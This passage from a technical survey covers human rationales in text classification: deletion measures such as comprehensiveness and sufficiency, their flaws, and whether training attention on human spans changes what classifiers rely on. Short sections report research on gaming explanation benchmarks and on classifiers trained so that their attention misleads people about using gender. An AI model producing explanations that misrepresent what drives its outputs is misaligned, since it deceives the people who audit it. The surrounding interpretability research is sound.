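Researchers often prompt larger models for reasons instead of training them on human spans. Vargas and colleagues prompted two 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to classify comments. Including moral rationales in the task improved hate speech detection by about 2 to 3%, with no training on the marked spans. Large models can also replace human annotators, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes methods in which a large model writes the reasons and a small one is trained on them. These reasons are written out rather than highlighted, but they remove the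 cost of human marking when rationales are compared with extra labels.

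## Testing human spans by deletion

The small gains from training on marked spans leave open whether a classifier relies on the words people mark. A researcher can test this by deleting the spans, or deleting everything else, and running the classifier again. The test works on any classifier, including one trained only on labels.

### Two measures and a worked example

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures based on the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it predicted for the full text:

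comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the span

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the span alone

If the classifier relied on the span, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Either score can be negative, because a classifier sometimes becomes more confident when it has less text.

Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence is 0.55 on the marked spans alone, 0.80 on the review without them and 0.50 on an empty text. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

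These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how far the confidence could have fallen. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore compare them with the fall on an empty text, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. They also reverse the sufficiency scale, so that 1 means no fall in confidence. The spans score 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 on this scale, and marking nothing at all would score 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The normalised measures are:

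normalised sufficiency = (0.65 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.125

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. (Carton and colleagues treat any rise in confidence as no change.)

The full review raises the classifier's confidence by 0.40 over an empty text. The spans alone raise it by only 0.05, while the unmarked text alone raises it by 0.30. This suggests that the classifier gets most of its confidence from text the annotator did not mark. The scores would be the same whether that text was an actor's name or further praise that the annotator had no need to mark.

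For attribution methods, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in confidence. On film reviews, this average, called comprehensiveness, was 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for gradients, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. Attention was the least faithful of the three methods by this measure, although it matched the human spans best. LIME was the most faithful and matched them worst.

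### Human spans in six datasets

Carton and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply these measures systematically to human spans. They used film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI, SST and WikiAttack. WikiAttack contains 115,859 comments by Wikipedia editors, and annotators had marked the personal attacks in 1,049 of them. An algorithm derived the SST spans from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so nobody had marked those spans as reasons for a label.

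They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset:

- logistic regression, which adds up word weights
- a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees
- an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word
- RoBERTa, a pretrained language model

RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but human spans had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for the simple models on five of the six datasets (on the reversed scale, where lower is worse). Their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, at between 0.3 and 0.5, than for logistic regression and random forests, where it was very low.

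Much of this difference comes from how confident the classifiers are. An empty span scores 0.90 for sufficiency if a cautious classifier's confidence falls from 0.60 on the full text to 0.50 on an empty one, but 0.51 if RoBERTa's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.50. Normalising removed the general trend for weaker classifiers to get better sufficiency scores, but it distorted the scores for logistic regression on SST. That classifier was so unsure of its predictions that Carton and colleagues were dividing by very small numbers, which made its scores very high.

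Normalising also changed the comparison between labels. In WikiAttack, annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks and less than 5% in harmless comments, but RoBERTa had higher sufficiency on the harmless comments because it predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. After normalisation, the spans in harmless comments were barely better than no span. In FEVER, deleting the evidence seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones before normalisation, but not afterwards. In film reviews and MultiRC, deletion still mattered more for the negative label after normalisation, so the classifier's default prediction can't explain that difference.

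The scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing. Two versions of a classifier can therefore be equally accurate but give the same human spans different scores. Researchers still use the normalised measures, as in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which tests explanations of classifiers for human rights cases.

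### Faults of the span, the classifier and the measure

A bad score doesn't always mean that the annotator marked the wrong words. Carton and colleagues give four examples, again with sufficiency on the reversed scale:

| Text | What the annotator marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage about the album *No Way Out*, with the claim that it came out in 1997 | Evidence that leaves out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
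| An abusive comment containing two attacks | One of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" down on the couch | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| "makes sense . have a good one ." | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the first two cases, the problem is the span. The marked words leave out the album's title, so nobody could check the claim from them alone. In the abusive comment, the marked attack is enough for the label, but after the researcher deletes it, the classifier can still use the other attack.

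In the third case, the annotator marked exactly the words that conflict, "sits" and "laying". Carton and colleagues blame the classifier, which has apparently not learned that a man who is sitting is not lying down. But its confidence almost vanished when they deleted the two words, so it must have used them in the full sentences. It may handle the contrast well in a sentence and fail when given only those two words, in which case the problem is with the test.

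The fourth case is a fault of the measure. The empty span scores as almost perfectly sufficient only because the classifier predicts "no attack" when given no text.

### Accuracy on the spans alone

Sufficiency measures changes in confidence, which may not affect the predicted label. Carton and colleagues therefore also measured RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on spans, and trained and tested on spans.

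At least one of the span conditions beat full texts on four of the six datasets. Training on spans as well as testing on them helped on four datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI. Zaidan and colleagues found in 2007 that spans alone train a poor classifier, but they tested theirs on complete reviews, so the results don't conflict. Testing on spans requires human spans for every test text, and in e-SNLI the position of the marks can reveal the label.

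Sufficiency often did not match accuracy. On MultiRC, the spans had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa was more accurate with the spans than with the full text. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. One reason is that sufficiency depends on the classifier's confidence in the label it predicted from the full text, even if that label was wrong. If the classifier mislabels the full text but labels the span correctly, its confidence in the original label drops sharply, so a helpful span gets a bad score.

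Neither measure penalises padding. A span that covers the entire text is perfectly sufficient and as comprehensive as possible. To detect padding, Carton and colleagues removed random words from the spans, 5% more at each step, and recalculated both scores. A word removed from the span goes back into the unmarked text, where it may restore the classifier's confidence and so reduce comprehensiveness. They expected four patterns:

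| Marked words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Few, and all needed | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Several that make the same point | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Many that are irrelevant | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Several that work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

Spans in film reviews, SST and WikiAttack mostly repeated the same point. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words tended to support the label only in combination, as "sits" and "laying" do. These differences are consistent with the tasks, but Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotators' instructions.

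### Cut-up text

Deleting the highlighted spans from a review, or keeping only those spans, produces text unlike the whole reviews the classifier was trained on. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The classifier's confidence might fall because evidence was removed or because the input is out-of-distribution.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained classifier, removing the words certainly caused the change in confidence, but that the classifier's response to strange text depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started training with. People who see a score for a highlight expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

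Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word, and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. The classifier never saw this symbol during training on the task, so its response is largely arbitrary. If its confidence in the positive label is 0.95 for "enchanting" and 0.50 for the mask token, the word's importance is 0.45. If another training run produces 0.90 for the mask token, the importance is only 0.05, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "enchanting".

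Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets and removed the same random words in five ways. On SST-2, replacing words with zeros reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask token. Cutting words out, as Carton and colleagues did, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them from the attention layers. Since the removed words were the same, these differences must come from how the classifiers react to the altered text.

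### Redundant evidence

Deletion can also miss evidence that the classifier uses. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a researcher masks "great", the second sentence is still enough for a positive label, so the classifier's confidence barely changes, even if it relied on the word when it was present.

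This particularly affects human spans when annotators mark only enough evidence to support the label. A classifier that uses all the praise in a review will lose little confidence without the marked part, so comprehensiveness will be low. Despite this kind of marking, the film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets for RoBERTa.

The pathology reports studied by Metzner and colleagues fit the expected pattern better. The specialists' spans covered about 4% of the words in a report, and had similar sufficiency to published scores for other human rationales but lower comprehensiveness. Sufficiency was higher and comprehensiveness lower for cancer sites with more training reports. Metzner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' greater confidence on common sites, since specialists have no obvious reason to mark those reports differently.

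How much redundancy matters depends on how the classifier combines evidence. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two artificial models that have four inputs, which we can think of as words:

- The first adds 0.7 if word 1 or word 2 is present, and 0.3 if word 3 or word 4 is present.
- The second adds 0.7 only if words 1 and 2 are both present, and 0.3 only if words 3 and 4 are both present.

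Both models give a score of 1 when all four words are present. Deleting word 1 does not change the first model's score but lowers the second's by 0.7. Edin and colleagues deleted the words one after another and averaged the drops in score. The best possible order of deletion gave an average of 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of the first model could not score higher than 0.6.

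Real classifiers differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Carton and colleagues' correction would not remove this difference. Both artificial models output 1 on the full input and 0 on an empty one, so the correction would only divide their scores by 1.

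Edin and colleagues instead search for the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words can achieve on a given text, then rescale the actual score to that range. The rescaling changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Their method needs a ranking of the words, but annotators usually mark words without ranking them.

### Raising scores without better explanations

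Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a classifier can get excellent deletion scores without any change to its predictions or explanations on normal texts. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They added a second program, trained to detect whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them. Complete texts went to the original classifier. The program gave a confidence of 1 in the original label for highlighted words alone, and 0 for a text without them.

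In one illustration, a classifier is 70% sure that "I like this movie. The acting is great" is positive, and 40% sure after the highlighted words are deleted. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, here 0.3. When an added program changes the 40% to zero, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest possible score for this text.

The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, where each method highlighted 10% of the words:

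| Source of the highlight | Original classifier | With the added program |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the added program, even random highlights scored higher than LIME did with the original classifier. Sufficiency changed much less on these reviews, because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the highlighted words. It was also about 78% confident without them, which is another sign of how repetitive film reviews are.

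The experiment shows that deletion scores depend on behaviour that never appears on normal texts. Published scores for ordinary classifiers aren't necessarily inflated, since nobody would build such a program by accident. The risk of inflated scores is greatest when researchers train a classifier to get good deletion scores, because it could learn to treat fragments differently instead of relying more on the highlighted words.

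### Retraining and training on masked text

One remedy is to retrain the classifier after removing words, so that it learns from incomplete texts like those it is tested on. This method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), originated in image recognition. A researcher removes the supposedly important words from the training and test texts and trains a new classifier. If those words mattered, its accuracy should be lower than that of a classifier trained after random removal.

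Redundancy remains a problem because the new classifier can learn from "I really liked it" when "great" is missing. In the 2021 study, Madsen and colleagues therefore removed words in steps of 10% and recalculated the attributions after each step. Once "great" is gone, a working attribution method should pick out "liked". No attribution method was consistently the most faithful across eight datasets and two kinds of classifier. On a set of long medical records about diabetes, the gradient method passed the test only when they recalculated the attributions.

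With human spans, the equivalent would be to ask annotators to mark each text again after every round of removal. Metzner and colleagues in effect did a single round when they trained classifiers on reports without the specialists' spans. Retraining always tests a different classifier from the one that needs explaining. Here the retrained classifier had to learn without the spans, so the tiny loss of accuracy doesn't show that the original ignored them.

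Training on incomplete texts from the start avoids this. Hase and colleagues gave the classifier a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words also mattered much less.

Deletion scores often got worse when classifiers were trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues tried many random highlights for each text and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 for ordinary classifiers to 0.32 for those trained on incomplete texts. The researchers suggest that with ordinary classifiers, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme. High scores on ordinary classifiers may partly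 reflect erratic reactions to incomplete texts. These highlights were machine-selected, and it isn't clear that scores for human spans would change as much.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed this approach further. In each training batch, they left half the texts complete and masked anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half. Before scoring an explanation, they used a statistical test to check that the masked texts resembled what the classifier had seen in training. They applied the method to 16 datasets. Attribution methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful, presumably because they no longer depended on the classifier's predictions on unfamiliar input.

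*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the text and the model was trained on texts changed in that way. By this standard, most deletion scores for human spans, including those of Carton and colleagues, are not valid evidence of faithfulness.

Masked training has to happen before the test, so it can't be used on an ordinary classifier that is already in use. Hsia and colleagues also doubt that familiar input is enough. They examined EVAL-X, which judges highlights with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. From each film review, they chose ten words solely because those words were common in training reviews with the predicted label. The evaluating model still got 83.7% of the labels right from these words, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews.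 The highlights passed the test even though the classifier's only part in choosing them was to supply the label. Because EVAL-X tests a separate model, this result isn't direct evidence against masked training of the classifier itself.

### Sufficiency as a measure of the surrounding text

If sufficiency measured how informative a span is, spans with good scores should also be good for training. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using the original scale, on which a score near zero is good. They trained four language models of similar size: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Six datasets provided 14 versions of the tasks:

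- deciding whether a sentence contains an argument, with test sentences on familiar or on new topics (two versions)
- film sentiment in SST (one)
- hate speech in HateXplain, with spans that combined everyone's marks or kept only the words all annotators had marked (two)
- the relation between two sentences in e-SNLI (one)
- deciding whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase (four)
- deciding whether a sentence names a person, organisation, place or other entity (four)

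The same human spans scored differently in different models. Average sufficiency was mostly positive for BERT, so the unmarked text added to its confidence in the correct label. It was negative overall for ModernBERT, so that model tended to be more confident in the correct label with the spans alone. Deleting the unmarked text and masking it gave similar averages, which suggests that the choice of method matters less for these averages than Hase and colleagues' results might imply.

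Kamp and colleagues then penalized each model during training when its attention differed from the human spans. Average performance improved on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across training runs in 5 of BERT's 6 cases, but in only 3 of Pythia's, 2 of ModernBERT's and none of GPT-Neo's. These counts are uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

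A few gains were large. BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments on new topics rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, and ModernBERT's score on one version of HateXplain rose by 22%. Pythia's score on the argument task fell by 7%.

Sufficiency did not predict these gains. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency tended to benefit more, but the correlation could easily have arisen by chance, and the other models showed little or no relationship. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to find the marked words.

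For individual texts, the results were the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. They looked at BERT on the argument task with new topics, after training with the attention penalty. It labelled 95% of texts correctly in the tenth with the highest sufficiency scores, where the spans seemed least adequate, and only 33% in the tenth with the lowest. One other model showed a similarly large gap on its own best task, while the gaps for the remaining two were small. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which models these were.)

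Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the surrounding text affects a prediction, and they propose calling it "contextual impact". The formula supports this reading, because it only compares a classifier's confidence in the correct label on the full text with its confidence on the span. If the confidence is 0.60 on both, sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. If another text gives 0.95 and its span gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.10, which is worse, although the second span is much stronger evidence by itself. In one of their SST examples, the span "the greatest family-oriented" gives more confidence in a positive label than the whole sentence does, because the other words lower that confidence.

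The link with correct predictions is weaker support because it is partly built into the calculation. Kamp and colleagues measured confidence in the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues measured confidence in the predicted one. With two possible labels, confidence in the correct label can fall by more than 0.5 only if the classifier was right about the full text, and can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was wrong. Kamp and colleagues report these thresholds for BERT on the argument task, but for the original model they follow from the arithmetic, whatever the annotators marked.

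Their comparison of the two kinds of HateXplain span has a similar problem. Sufficiency was better in all four models when the span included every word that any annotator had marked. They take this as evidence that disputed words are informative. That may be true, but a longer span also leaves less text to delete, and a span that covered the whole post would score a perfect zero.

They also recalculated sufficiency for BERT and Pythia after training with the attention penalty. The scores moved further from zero or became more variable, whereas they should have moved closer to zero if the models had learned to rely on the spans.

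## Whether training on spans changes what the classifier relies on

Researchers who penalise a classifier for departing from human spans usually hope it will learn to base its decisions on the words people mark. Its highlights would then be both plausible and faithful, and it should classify unfamiliar texts more accurately because it would depend less on incidental details such as a director's name. But the penalty acts on attribution scores, and training might bring those scores closer to the human spans without changing how the classifier decides.

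### Highlights that people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether training on spans produces highlights that people find better. They used the 2016 network that represents a film review as a weighted sum of its sentences. One version learned the sentence weights from marked spans, and the other learned them from the review labels alone. The version trained on spans labelled 90% of 200 test reviews correctly and the other 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

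Crowd workers then saw two copies of a review along with its label. One copy highlighted the three sentences that the span-trained network weighted most, and the other highlighted the three that the other network weighted most. The workers judged which copy's highlights better supported the label. They preferred the span-trained network's highlights for 43% of the reviews and the other network's for 20%, and rated the two equal for the rest. The span-trained network's highlights tended to be opinions, such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the other network's were often plot summary.

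This is good evidence of plausibility, but the workers couldn't know which sentences had influenced the network. The network's design offers some reassurance, because it computes each sentence's vector from that sentence alone and multiplies that vector by the sentence's weight. A sentence with a weight near zero therefore usually has little effect on the label. Strout and colleagues did not test this by deleting sentences.

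The workers saw only the 166 reviews that both networks had labelled correctly. Judging by the accuracy figures, both networks got the same nine reviews wrong. On these, the span-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other network more often highlighted support for the right one. If the highlighted sentences caused the error, a faithful explanation should show them, but showing them also makes the wrong label look well founded, which is unhelpful to a user trying to catch mistakes. Strout and colleagues leave open which kind of highlight is better, and nine reviews are too few to establish the pattern.

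### A close match from a single attention head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, make a stronger claim, that training on spans makes highlights more faithful as well as more human-like. Their English classifier is BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head is a separate set of attention weights. BERT places a marker at the start of every text and predicts the label from the marker's final vector. Eilertsen and colleagues took the weights that a single head, in layer 8, gives to each word when it updates this marker. For a post of n words, they added this penalty:

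penalty = (1/n) × sum over all words of (a − r)²

Here a is the word's share of the head's attention, and r is 1 if at least half of the annotators who supplied spans marked the word and 0 otherwise. They multiplied the penalty by 10 and added it to the label loss, but only for offensive or hateful posts with marked spans. After training, the same head supplies the highlights.

The table compares the result on HateXplain with figures from earlier work. IoU F1 counts a highlight as a match if the words it shares with the human span make up more than half of all the words in either. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

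| Classifier and source of highlight | Macro F1 (labels) | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without spans, attention | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT without spans, LIME | 0.674 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Earlier span-trained BERT, attention | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Earlier span-trained BERT, LIME | 0.687 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
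| Eilertsen and colleagues, attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

IoU F1, which measures the match with human spans, is more than four times that of the earlier span-trained BERT, and sufficiency has also improved. Comprehensiveness has not improved and, at 0.417, is slightly lower than for a BERT trained without spans.

The difference from 0.447 is small, given that the score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.019. Judging by their precision (0.94) and recall (0.58), the new highlights also contained about 60% as many words as the human spans, and deleting fewer words usually lowers confidence less. So the table doesn't show that reliance on the highlighted words fell, but it contains no evidence that it rose.

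The better sufficiency score is weak evidence that training on spans changed what the classifier relies on, because LIME highlights for the ordinary BERT, which was not trained on spans, already scored 0.008. Researchers also disagree about what a score below zero means. Eilertsen and colleagues count it as an improvement, because the classifier is more confident without the distracting context. Vargas and colleagues, who later used the same kind of penalty, treat it as a sign that the highlight and the prediction do not match.

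On Brazilian Instagram comments, the span-trained classifier had a comprehensiveness of 0.454. The same language model with ordinary training scored 0.909 when explained with LIME and 0.846 with SHAP, a Shapley method. This comparison is loose because the LIME and SHAP figures come from an earlier study that explained only a sample of the offensive comments. Vargas and colleagues make a cleaner comparison between classifiers trained with and without the penalty. With the penalty, their main hate speech classifier's IoU F1 rose from 0.761 to 0.836, while its comprehensiveness fell from 0.173 to 0.153. Comprehensiveness rose in two of their four pairs of classifiers and fell in the other two.

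Further experiments by Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that matching the spans hardly reduces the classifier's performance. Raising the weight of the penalty from 0 to 100 increased IoU F1 from 0.02 to 0.57, while macro F1 for the labels stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. Training any head in layer 8 worked about equally well, as did averaging the heads in any layer from 6 to 11. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but one would also expect it if a single head could learn to attend to the marked words while the other 143 changed little.

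One of their examples fits this reading. A post uses a slur in a friendly way, and the classifier correctly labels it normal, yet the trained head gives the slur 99% of its attention. Since a slur is not a good reason to call a post normal, the head may just have learned to find words that annotators tend to mark, regardless of which label the classifier predicts.

### Checking with other attribution methods

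If a classifier has come to rely on the marked words, attribution methods not used in its training should also give those words higher scores. The table above allows a rough check. LIME's highlights matched human spans slightly less well for the earlier span-trained BERT (token F1 of 0.452) than for the ordinary one (0.468).

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, made this check systematically. They trained a RoBERTa-type language model on SST film sentences. In the usual setup, they added a penalty on attention in the top layer. They then scored the words with six methods:

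- top-layer attention, the method used in training
- attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers
- input × gradient, a gradient method
- ALTI and two versions of DecompX, which trace how much each input word contributes to the vectors in later layers

For each method, they calculated how often a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one. On this measure, 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The last two columns show results for a stricter kind of training, explained below.

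| Attribution method | No spans | Usual penalty on top-layer attention | Forced match, top-layer attention | Forced match, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX, with final classification step | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
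| DecompX, without it | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |

With the usual penalty, top-layer attention went from matching the marked spans worse than chance to matching them well. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, and the scores of the other four methods changed by 0.3 points or less. Most of the methods therefore suggest that little had changed, although attention alone would suggest that the classifier had learned to use the marked words. When Ferreira and colleagues scored the layers separately, only the top layer matched the spans better than before.

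### How the top layer can satisfy the penalty alone

Top-layer attention applies to vectors that already mix information from several words. Suppose only "enchanting" is marked in "Spielberg directs enchanting romance". The top layer could put all its attention on the position of "enchanting" even though a lower layer had filled that position with a mixture that is nine tenths "Spielberg".

| Word | Top-layer attention | Share of the mixture at "enchanting" | Share of what reaches the classifier |
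|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| directs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| enchanting | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| romance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is zero because top-layer attention exactly matches the span the annotator highlighted. But the label depends mostly on the director's name, and replacing the name would change most of what the classifier receives.

The last column multiplies the weights of the two layers, which is roughly how attention rollout works. The full method also accounts for the information each position keeps from the layer below. Because rollout scores depend on the attention weights in every layer, a penalty on them is harder to satisfy superficially. To lower the penalty, training has to change how the network mixes words from the first layer onward.

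### Forcing a real change

When Ferreira and colleagues applied the usual penalty to rollout, the match barely improved, from 27.9 to 28.7. They had chosen the training settings that gave the lowest label loss, but these left the penalty at about twice the lowest value it could reach.

They therefore tried a stricter method, first training a network on the penalty alone to see how low it could go, then training classifiers to minimise the label loss while keeping the penalty close to that limit. Forcing top-layer attention to match the marked words in this way still left the scores of most of the other methods unchanged. Forcing rollout to match them raised the scores of all six methods by 17 to 61 points, so these classifiers probably did rely more on the marked words.

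They were also worse at labelling. The table gives macro F1 in per cent, averaged over 15 training runs. The classifiers trained only on SST, so the other four test sets are out of domain.

| Test texts | No spans | Usual penalty, attention | Usual penalty, rollout | Forced match, attention | Forced match, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film sentences | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
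| Long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Yelp business reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 |
| IMDb film reviews | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| Amazon film and TV reviews | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 |

Forcing a match with rollout lowered the score on every test set, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. Forcing a match with input × gradient was worse. It reduced the average score on long film reviews to 75.8%, and results varied greatly between runs.

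The usual penalty brought small out-of-domain gains, but probably not by making classifiers rely more on the spans. The rollout version did almost as well as the attention version, although it changed hardly any attributions. Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual classifiers and found no link between how well a classifier's attributions matched human spans and how well it labelled out-of-domain texts.

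Much of the gain came from fewer bad training runs. The attention penalty cut the standard deviation between runs on long film reviews from 4.4 points to 2.4. It may only make training steadier, in which case almost any mild constraint on attention might do the same.

To force matching, Ferreira and colleagues pushed the penalty close to its minimum, which discourages a classifier from using anything outside the spans, including valid evidence. The resulting performance losses therefore don't show that relying on the right words is harmful. They suggest that future work should look for how much pressure to apply and to which layers. A moderate increase in actual reliance on the spans might still help, but their usual penalty didn't produce one.

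### The dispute over attention

Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held up well in their tests, which were mainly on LSTMs.

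On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before applying attention. This fits the "Spielberg" example, since attention is a better guide to which words matter when each vector still represents a single word.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on "waste", from "what a waste of time". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction, and they argued that the two words can't both be responsible for it. Wallace had helped design the 2016 network that learned sentence weights from spans, and he and Jain acknowledge that he had presented such attention as a way to interpret a model.

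Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiments with changed weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, after training. No actual network had produced those weights, and an average IMDb review has 179 of them to adjust. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

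They instead trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. The new networks did so, though their attention differed less from the original's than in the earlier experiments. They then gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, its F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend to different words. The original attention had therefore picked out words that are informative about the label. But a word can be informative even if the original network didn't use it, so this test doesn't establish faithfulness either.

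Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful. They also conclude that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. Five years later, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found that the debate had not conclusively settled the question.

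The dispute was mostly about ordinary training, where nothing rewards a network for attending to one set of words and using another. A penalty on attention does reward this, so attention is less trustworthy as evidence after training on spans than after ordinary training. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers that used gender while their attention misled people into thinking they ignored it. Training on human spans can also produce misleading attention, even if nobody intends it.

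Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) argue in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that, because many sets of attention weights are compatible with a prediction, one can choose a set that people find plausible. Training an LSTM's attention on human spans made it match those spans better on all three of their datasets and reduced accuracy only on e-SNLI. This is a reasonable way to produce readable highlights, but the more freely one can choose the weights without affecting the prediction, the less one can learn from them about what caused it.

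### How defenders of span training can reply

No attribution method is perfectly faithful, so the methods that Ferreira and colleagues used as a check could have missed a change in the classifier. The forced rollout match is the best evidence against this, because all six methods responded strongly when training altered the whole network. ALTI and DecompX were also the most faithful of the six in deletion tests on the ordinary classifier. They could still have missed a subtle change, and the rise in ALTI scores under the usual penalty may reflect a small but real change.

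A better objection is that the evidence is narrow. Ferreira and colleagues tested one language model on one task, with spans that an algorithm had derived from phrase ratings. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not test any. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, an attention penalty helped BERT recognise arguments on new topics, but the benefit was not consistent across tasks and models. BERT may have learned to ignore topic words, but better scores on new topics can't confirm this.

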